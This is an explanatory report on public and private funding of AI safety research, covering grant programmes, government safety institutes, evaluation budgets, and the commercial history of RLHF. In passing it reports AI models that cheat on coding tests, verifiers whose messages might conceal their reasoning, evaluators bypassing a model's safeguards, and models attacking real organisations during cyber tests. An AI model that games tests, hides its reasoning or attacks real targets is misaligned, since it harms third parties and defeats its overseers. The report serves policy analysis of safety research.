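LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, since a system without goals has less reason to deceive anyone. But the two parts might still exchange messages that look sensible to people without revealing the actual reasoning. A useful test would be to plant errors in the explanations and measure how many the verifier catches and how often a person reading the exchange can tell why.

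Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received a grant to make training more predictable. During training, a program called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many different sets of numbers can produce equally few errors, and developers can't easily predict which set the optimiser will reach. One set might lead a coding assistant to fix programs, while another might lead it to cheat on the tests.

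The Stanford method treats training like a ball rolling without friction across a landscape, where the height represents the model's error. Because the ball keeps its energy, the researchers can calculate how likely it is to end up in different places. They want to find out whether the method works on models of a meaningful size, and whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

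The same project will examine whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. If so, every AI company would want the change, whether or not it made their models safer. The project might therefore have failed the NSF's test for side effects if it had proposed nothing else. Its attempt to control which solution training finds is a better reason for public funding, because no company can count on profiting from it.

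Other grants funded work further from computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. One of their subjects is memory. A developer can make an AI agent forget an earlier conversation, which an employer can't do with an employee.

In February 2026, AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants and already has smaller ones, such as a Challenge Fund with awards of up to £200,000. But any researcher who had spent the spring preparing for the second round could not apply for it. Stop-start funding is a particular problem for alignment because a university may need several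 years of secure funding before it will hire a new professor.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only if there was mathematical evidence that the action was safe. For an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

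1. Engineers and AI systems build a mathematical model of the grid.
2. People write a specification of what the AI must avoid. They might require that it raise the chance of a blackout by no more than one in a million.
3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid and produces a proof that the controller meets this limit.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the controller runs only if the proof is valid.

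Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. But the proof covers only the mathematical model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that extreme cold can shut down gas power stations, a controller could pass the check and still cause a blackout. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI takes over the proofs, people will need to examine the specifications and assumptions most carefully.

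ARIA originally divided the work into three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems that could use the tools, and trials in real industries. In November 2025 it cancelled the main part of the machine learning work shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that companies' models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that the models would soon have many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

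ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the tools. That fits the case for public funding well, because the government stopped paying for something companies were about to do anyway. The decision also shows a risk of funding research in a fast-moving field. ARIA had designed the programme less than two years earlier, and teams that had nearly finished their applications had wasted their time. An agency with slower procedures might have awarded the £18 million only because it had promised to.

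ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of trials on physical systems such as energy and transport, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that developers could offer dangerous AI abilities only through a gatekeeper, but companies had since released very capable general-purpose models to the public. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved from controlling advanced AI towards building defences around it, and now aims mainly to make software and infrastructure harder to attack.

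Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of security, for use in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He cited DARPA's HACMS as evidence that this kind of software can be secure, and hoped that AI would make the proofs faster and cheaper. The tools might also help with alignment, because a coding assistant can't succeed by cheating on its tests if it has to prove that its program is correct in every case.

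ARIA will release the tools for anyone to use, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on them. The models would get better at mathematical reasoning, partly at public expense. He presents this as good for both sides, since more capable models would also make the tools more useful. People who worry about the speed of AI development may see it as a drawback.

The results are preliminary. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of how drugs move through them. The team has identified uses for the technology and is working with companies to test it, but ARIA gives no figures for drugs delivered on time or money saved. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

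### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada has supported alignment research by joining the British-led fund. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, chose four projects that draw on subjects such as game theory, statistics and physics (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each gets computing resources and $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, names two of the recipients as Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang.

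The four grants total $660,000 for the first year, a tiny amount compared with the cost of training a leading model. A joint fund makes countries less tempted to free-ride, because each one supports its own researchers and can see that the others are contributing. Australia's AI Safety Institute has also joined. A small country can benefit from the fund's expert reviewers without setting up its own selection process.

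The European Union has often funded research networks. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, started in 2022 with more than €7 million of EU money for 26 universities, research institutes and companies. Its members work on guarantees of robustness, training AI without exposing private data, and human oversight of AI decisions. Split equally among the members over three years, the money comes to less than €100,000 each per year, enough for about one researcher. A grant like this can help scientists work together and agree on common tests, but it can't pay for many large experiments.

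Singapore's government put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. The centre works on "trust technologies", such as methods that let several hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records. The government later made it the country's AI safety institute. Its budget was larger than that of the Alignment Project's first round, but much of its work is about privacy, so the two budgets aren't directly comparable.

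### When AI companies help to pay

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its £27 million. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it, so the £27 million is not all government spending. The government announced how much OpenAI contributed, but not how much the other companies did.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects and only allows more of the projects that experts have already reviewed to go ahead. The dates support this, since applicants submitted their final proposals in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its gift the following February. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the money.

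However, the fund's rules are looser than OpenAI's promise, because they let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI may have chosen not to use this right, but another company could use it to favour research that suits its products. AISI could clear this up by publishing which funder paid for each project and whether that funder had scored it.

A company can also influence a fund without choosing any projects. AISI tests OpenAI's models, and if AISI hopes for another gift from OpenAI, it may be less willing to fund research that could embarrass the company. There is no evidence that this has happened. The risk would be smaller if companies committed their money for several years and had no say in whether a particular fund got more.

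Advisers' affiliations can create conflicts of interest, as money can. The UK government lists Bengio among the fund's advisers, and his organisation received a grant. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In a field this small, a fund that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of its best reviewers. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest during assessment. That is sensible, but outsiders can't judge how well it works unless AISI also says who took part in each decision.

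OpenAI gives a plausible reason for supporting outside researchers. The company concentrates on research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. Those theories may become much more important if today's methods stop working on more capable models. The argument for public funding is similar, and OpenAI's reasoning suggests that it doesn't expect to do all the necessary work itself.

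In October 2026, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, promised a much larger contribution: computing worth $250 million over five years for British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, or about £37 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used in February, which is more than the Alignment Project's entire first round.

The comparison somewhat overstates NVIDIA's contribution. Like the credits promised to the AI Biosecurity Lab, the computing is less useful to researchers than the same amount in cash. NVIDIA will pay for access through British cloud providers that are its partners, so it may get some of the money back when they buy its chips. When it announced the gift, NVIDIA had not yet agreed the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms.

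Most of the computing will go to the wider British research community, with a share for Imperial College London and two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. The announcement doesn't explain who will choose the projects. Some of the research will use NVIDIA's security software. The work could improve products many people rely on, but a researcher may find it awkward to publish serious flaws in a product whose maker supplies the computing. An independent panel should allocate the computing time, and researchers should be free to publish whatever they find.

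The new laboratories also work on topics other than safety. The Oxford laboratory studies how AI systems can learn and adapt, and the UCL laboratory is exploring new designs for AI models. NVIDIA has reserved the computing for safety and security research, but someone will have to decide whether projects such as one on agents that learn from their mistakes qualify.

### Have the grants made AI safer?

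Grants, papers, software tools and trained researchers are easy to count, but it is much harder to show that a grant has made AI safer. A grant does that only if the research works, a developer or regulator uses it, and the result prevents harm that would otherwise have happened.

| Programme | What it has produced | What would show that it made people safer |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, HACMS | Secure software for a drone and a helicopter | Fewer successful attacks on systems that use such software |
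| DARPA, Explainable AI | Explanation tools and studies of users | People at work catching more of an AI's mistakes |
| DARPA, GARD | Testing software and photographs | Products that resist attacks that used to succeed |
| Alignment Project | 60 projects, most of them probably unfinished | Developers training safer models with a funded method |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Early tools and models of supply chains | Proven software protecting real infrastructure |

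HACMS comes closest, because attackers tried to defeat the software and failed. Even there, the research took years to prove useful. The helicopter used seL4, the core of a secure operating system, which a government-funded Australian laboratory had finished verifying in 2009. An evaluator who checked the Australian work after two years would have found no attacks that it had prevented.

The Alignment Project is too young to judge. It recommends that projects last six months to two years, so some could run into 2028. As far as AISI's announcements show, no developer has adopted a published result from any of the three projects that AISI describes in detail.

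AISI could find out more by following the 41 shortlisted teams that it turned down. If most of them did the same research with other money, the grants probably changed less than they seem to, but if most gave up, the grants made the research possible. AISI should compare teams with similar scores, because the best proposals would have had a better chance of finding other funding. There may be only ten or twenty such teams on each side of the cut-off, so the comparison could detect only a large difference.

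Failed projects can be useful too. If the Stanford researchers find that their method doesn't work on large models, other teams can avoid spending money on the same idea. A journal may not publish that result, but AISI already requires a final report from every project. AISI could publish all 60 reports, with sensitive details removed.

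## What do government AI safety institutes add?

An AI safety institute is a public body that employs its own researchers, whereas a research grant pays people outside government. The institute's researchers test AI models, often before release, and look for better ways to test them. A university with a grant would find this hard to do, because developers won't share unreleased models with every academic who asks, and few academics are allowed to read classified documents about weapons.

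An institute can also react faster than a grant programme. An Alignment Project grant can run for two years, but a government that hears about a powerful new model wants to know within weeks what the model can do. The Institute for Progress describes the US government's response in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and financial officials called bank bosses to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. The United States already had a testing institute, so founding one isn't enough to prepare a government.

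### From an access agreement to a published result

Government institutes test models before release by agreement with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). No law required this. The developer gets an expert test, which may draw partly on secret information it can't access, and the institute gets an early look at the model.

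Zero Energy, a cyber test that Britain's AISI reported in December 2026, is a good example of the later steps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes it:

1. AISI built an imitation of the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Designing, building and securing it took five months.
2. AISI ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with an attack.
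3. The models attacked the network, which had no human defenders.
4. Both succeeded the first time AISI used the test. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help.
5. AISI published the result on its blog on 1 December and said that it would test other companies' models too.

Before publishing a result, testers have to work out how the model got it. IFP explains that they may need to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved the problem, tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in the process. A tester who looked only at the booking would miss the mistake.

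AISI called the Zero Energy result a lower bound on what the models can do, because they did original security research of a kind the institute hadn't seen before and could probably do more. But a real company has staff who might notice an intruder and disconnect the network. So even if the test understates the models' abilities, a company may not be able to use it to judge how likely they are to break into its network.

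A single success also isn't enough to estimate how often a model would succeed. In another AISI test from 2026, taking over a simulated network required 32 steps, and one model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the next model succeeded 5 times out of 10, AISI couldn't be confident that it was better. Counting the steps each model completes helps, because a model that fails at step 30 is much closer to succeeding than one that fails at step 5. An attacker who can keep trying also doesn't need a high success rate, since five attempts at 30% each would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

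Testing can cause harm. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during AISI tests. An institute that studies dangerous abilities therefore has to spend part of its budget on containing the models.

### Britain's institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security and crime. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has more than 100 technical staff.

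AISI's budget is roughly £60 million a year, based on an Associated Press report that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised AISI an extra £120 million for testing new systems, research and technical standards, but didn't say how many years the money has to last. If it covers four years, it will raise AISI's annual budget by about half.

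AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. A tester supplies the tasks and a way of scoring them. Inspect passes the tasks to a model, lets the model run programs in a sealed-off part of the computer, and records everything it does. Inspect is a public good because others, such as a university in another country, can use it to repeat or adapt AISI's test without writing the software again.

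### The American centre and its three names

The US Department of Commerce announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for industry.

The institute published its first two tests of new models in late 2024. In one, its staff examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testing its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and whether its safeguards worked. They got past the safeguards with methods anyone could find online. The other test, of OpenAI's o1, is described by Brookings as a pre-deployment evaluation, but the institute published it on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI could have used the findings before the launch, but the public saw them only afterwards.

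In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick narrowed the institute's focus to national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government. Within two weeks, the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

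### What the American centre costs

Reports of the centre's budget differ because some count a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which is the figure the Associated Press uses. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation and gets $15 million a year.

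Either sum is far below what IFP thinks the centre needs. It listed the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, estimated the staff each would require, and arrived at $84 million a year:

| Work | Annual cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 |
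| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing | about 32 |
| Total | 84 |

IFP says that with $26 million, the centre could run its most important tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, but would have little time to work with industry or other governments.

The $84 million may well be too low. IFP assumes that an evaluation can run for many years before it needs a major update, so engineers who finish building one can move on to other work. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and the models solved it on the first attempt. A test that all leading models pass can't distinguish between them, so an institute has to keep building harder ones. IFP also budgets only about $6 million for computing, which may not be enough when testers want to run an AI agent for hours and repeat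 the test dozens of times.

One of IFP's figures seems too high, however. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on the centre if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain spends on AISI. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, roughly four times as much as the British government. AISI's budget is about $80 million, so the same share of US spending would be about $320 million.

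A budget of $84 million would break even if it saved nine lives a year, by the method described earlier. But test results can save lives only if a developer or a government acts on them.

### What Congress has done

In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately and could provide less.

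Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want a dispute over the sum to hold up the bill. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress.

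Before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, the White House asked for $27 million for the 2027 financial year, which is close to IFP's cheaper option. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and other science agencies as a way to make the country more competitive, but this general support doesn't determine how much money the centre will get.

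NIST's managers could raise the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million without Congress. According to IFP, they can move about 70% of a $1.1 billion research account between projects. The increase would take about 9% of that flexible money, but NIST's other laboratories would lose the same amount.

### Who runs the American centre?

In April 2026, the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its test results.

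CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a 12 October report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

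The Associated Press gave a similar account on 8 November. It reported that the centre still had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research. Two former government officials told it anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to a risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and to his new Super Intelligence Force.

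Trump announced the Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The White House has released little detail about the Force, so its formal authority over the centre is unclear. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing other media, says the Force has 120 days to report on subjects including AI risks and standards for advanced models. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches.

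Some of the Force's work overlaps with the centre's. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. The centre could supply much of the evidence for both, but people close to the president now make the decisions.

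Clayton may have gained more direct influence over the centre in November. Cairncross left his job as National Cyber Director, and Clayton took over as acting director until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the reported plan still applies, some of the centre's senior staff now answer partly to the head of the Force.

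### Are public testers more independent than companies?

The main argument for public testing is that a government is neutral because it doesn't sell the model. But civil servants work for politicians with their own aims. The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so evidence that an American model is dangerous could be as unwelcome to the White House as to the company that built it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy. He thinks this approach overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

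There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House changed a test result. The centre might have stopped publishing because it had lost staff, or because its findings would have helped hackers. White House officials were reportedly helping to manage the centre by about April, a few months before Congress asked about the missing reports. That timing is consistent with political pressure but doesn't prove it. Whatever the reason, outsiders can no longer check the centre's work, and its testing is of little use to them while the findings stay secret.

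Some people reasonably argue that moving the centre closer to the president could give it more influence and perhaps more money. A test that no minister reads is also wasted, and the Commerce Department hadn't protected the centre from losing two directors in four months. But the centre could brief the White House in private and still publish its findings with the secret parts removed.

Britain does better on publication, as the Zero Energy result shows. But that result is a weak test of AISI's independence, because OpenAI may not mind people hearing that its models are extremely capable. The American finding in 2024 that Claude's safeguards had failed was more awkward for Anthropic. AISI would show its independence more convincingly if it regularly published results like that and named any company that refused it access.

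AISI is also part of a government department, so a future minister could replace its leaders or stop its reports. British ministers have reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies, which are helping to supply the new AI Biosecurity Lab.

Public ownership therefore replaces one conflict of interest with a political one, which clear rules can limit. A government could appoint the institute's director for a fixed term, set its budget several years ahead and require it to publish results within, say, 90 days of a test. There is a precedent at NIST, which since 2017 has tested face recognition software that companies submit voluntarily, and ranked the programs by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and races. Users of a regular ranking like this would notice if it failed to appear.

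Having institutes in several countries also helps. In December 2026, anyone who wanted a government's view of OpenAI's newest models could read AISI's, even though the American centre had not published one. The United States was free-riding on research British taxpayers had funded.

### Testing by permission

A car safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it into a wall without asking the manufacturer. An AI safety institute can likewise test an open-weight model without asking the developer, because anyone can download and run it. But the institute needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model that exists only on the company's computers. If the company refuses, or allows access for only two days, the institute has to accept that.

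An institute could become cautious because it might lose early access to the next model if it published a harsh report, although a company that withdrew access after a bad result would also attract suspicion. The access agreements may also be less voluntary than they look. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the Trump administration already runs something close to a pre-release approval system.

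Three bills would give the government firmer powers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them, and would let the Commerce Department's secretary block a release. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers could have released several new generations of models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act would impose fewer detailed rules. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations.

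Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and appear eager to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes such a law more likely, but Trump could still veto it.

Companies are also hiring their own outside evaluators, partly because the White House accord requires audits. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press report what role that leaves for government testing. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, gave one possible answer in an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Private auditors could report to a company's board, while government officials remained able to check the company's claims themselves. The government would need skilled testers for this, and could use them mainly on subjects such as weapons,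 where private auditors lack the secret information.

### Competing for staff

An institute needs the same people as the companies it tests. IFP based its estimate on a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits and other costs bring the total to about $350,000 per person. At that rate, the centre's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. Senior researchers would cost more, and NIST would need to use special pay rules to hire them.

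Some people will accept lower pay because the work is important, or because they want to see models from every company instead of just one. They are less likely to accept it if the centre keeps losing its directors and they can't publish what they find. The House bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well.

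Companies and philanthropists could help pay for NIST's fellowships and joint projects through a foundation proposed in a bill called the EPIC Act. IFP recommends the foundation as an addition to public funding. But if AI companies funded the fellowships, they would be paying some of the people who test their models. The foundation could avoid this by accepting money for testers only from donors with no stake in AI companies.

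Institutes can also borrow specialists from other agencies. The Department of Energy employs nuclear weapons scientists, for example, so the US institute doesn't need its own team. This saves money, but the institute has to wait until the department can spare its scientists.

### Institutes in other countries

In November 2024, the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. Its members do different jobs. Canada's institute mainly supports research, including through CIFAR. Japan's writes guidance for companies on how to test their models and coordinates the work of several ministries. Singapore's is based at a university and develops testing methods and tools. Australia's, the newest of the four, tests models and advises regulators on where existing laws fall short.

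Smaller institutes don't need to copy AISI's whole programme, since they can use Inspect and read AISI's published results. They can add more by testing what larger institutes might overlook. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Japanese or Malay, and an institute in Tokyo or Singapore is well placed to test for this.

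## Can safety research make money?

Safety research can earn money by making an AI product good enough that more people pay for it. It can also become a product itself, such as a filter that a bank buys for its chatbot, or persuade cautious customers to trust AI enough to start using it. There is good evidence that safety research has improved products, and investors are funding companies that sell safety products. There is much less evidence that trust increases sales.

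### A better product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known piece of safety research to become commercially valuable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI, then a non-profit, and at Google's DeepMind used people's judgements to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. The method had no obvious customers then, but five years later OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

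Researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT started telling the story.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained it:

1. **Demonstrations:** Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
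2. **Comparisons:** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 requests to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. **Reinforcement:** The language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored each answer, and training adjusted the language model to get higher scores.

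The reward model turns two scores into a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If A scores three points higher, the prediction rises to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. Rankings save time because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from.

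In the third step, the language model could learn to produce strange answers that get high scores although nobody would like them. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty from each score:

reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

- **r** is the reward model's score for the answer.
- **p_new** is how likely the language model now is to give that answer.
- **p_old** is how likely it was to do so after the first step.
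- **β** (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

If β were 0.1 and training had made an answer eight times as likely, the penalty would be 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.2 points. Training can still change the model's answers, but only where the gain in score exceeds the penalty.

### What people preferred

Contractors compared the finished models' answers without the researchers telling them which to prefer. They chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers over those of the same-size GPT-3 model 85% of the time. Even when the researchers gave GPT-3 carefully chosen examples to help it, they still chose InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

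People preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets), to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The computing power needed to produce each word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a company could give people answers they liked more for about 1% of the running cost.

The extra training also took little computing. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations a second for a day. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60, and training on the demonstrations took another 4.9, together less than 2% of the original amount. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the years of earlier research.

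The contractors weren't customers and had to guess what the person who wrote each request wanted. They agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data, and with requests that customers had originally sent to GPT-3.

The method also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3, at first, on several standard tests of reading and translation. Safety researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in removed most, but not all, of the loss. A company is unlikely to adopt a safety method that greatly reduces performance, so research on lowering the alignment tax can help a method reach the market.

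### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who built products on its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. OpenAI's choice of default is better evidence of commercial value than contractors' ratings, because the company could lose customers if it chose badly.

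ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) trained it with the same methods, starting from a newer model. The main change was that trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data.

It is much harder to say how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. Safety researchers argued about this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by a researcher who had helped develop the method. One commenter thought human feedback was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The researcher who wrote the post replied that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was much easier to use than OpenAI's earlier products, and that the public hadn't realised how good language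 models already were. He thought training on good example conversations alone would have worked about as well.

The InstructGPT results count somewhat against that last claim. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the fully trained model to one of the same size that had only been trained to imitate demonstrations. But people don't necessarily buy the model whose answers they prefer, and OpenAI never released two versions of ChatGPT to see which earned more. The commenter who made the $10 billion estimate later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile replies embarrassed the company in 2023, as an example of what happens without human feedback. That argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

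Human feedback almost certainly made money for OpenAI, though nobody can say how much. It also made money for OpenAI's rivals, which could use the published method.

### What the customers' preferences left out

The same experiment shows that a product can become much more attractive without becoming much safer. On tasks that required the model to use only the information supplied, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, a large improvement that customers would notice.

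Other results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction. It was no less biased than GPT-3. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow harmful instructions. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness to the user first, even if the user asked for something harmful. OpenAI acknowledged that models which follow instructions well may be easier to misuse. The improvement customers wanted most had therefore increased the need for models that refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI said that getting them to do so reliably was still an open problem.

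### Companies that sell safety

Some companies sell safety separately from the AI model. Investors and larger companies announced the following deals in 2025 and early 2026:

| What the company sells | Company | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models before release | Irregular | Raised $80 million |
| Filters for AI applications | CalypsoAI | F5, a networking and security company, agreed to buy it for $180 million |
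| Monitoring of AI in use | Arize AI | Raised $70 million |
| Interpretability | Goodfire | Raised $50 million, then $150 million |
| Audits and certificates | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Raised $15 million |

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. CalypsoAI's software checks what goes into and comes out of a company's AI applications. Arize records what an application does so that engineers can find out why it failed. Goodfire examines and changes the internal workings of models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company checks AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them.

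*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $268 million raised by all safety start-ups, but Irregular and Goodfire alone raised $280 million. The paper probably leaves out some deals or defines safety narrowly.

These sums reflect what investors expect, which may be very different from what customers pay. A start-up can raise $80 million and never make a profit. F5's purchase of CalypsoAI is stronger evidence of demand, because F5 already sells security to large businesses and presumably expects them to buy filters too. But F5 could also be wrong, and the price it paid included CalypsoAI's staff and future plans.

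The businesses also differ in how many customers they could have. Any company with a chatbot might buy a filter or a monitoring service, but only a few developers train models powerful enough to need Irregular's hardest tests, so losing one would be a serious loss. A tester that depends on so few customers has a conflict of interest, because it has to please the companies whose models it tests.

An AI developer can also charge for safety as part of its normal fee, as the provider does in Tsoy's economic model. If the developer charges a business extra for every word the AI processes, each sale costs the business more, so it sells less and uses the AI less. A flat subscription on top of the running costs avoids this.

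### How big is the assurance market?

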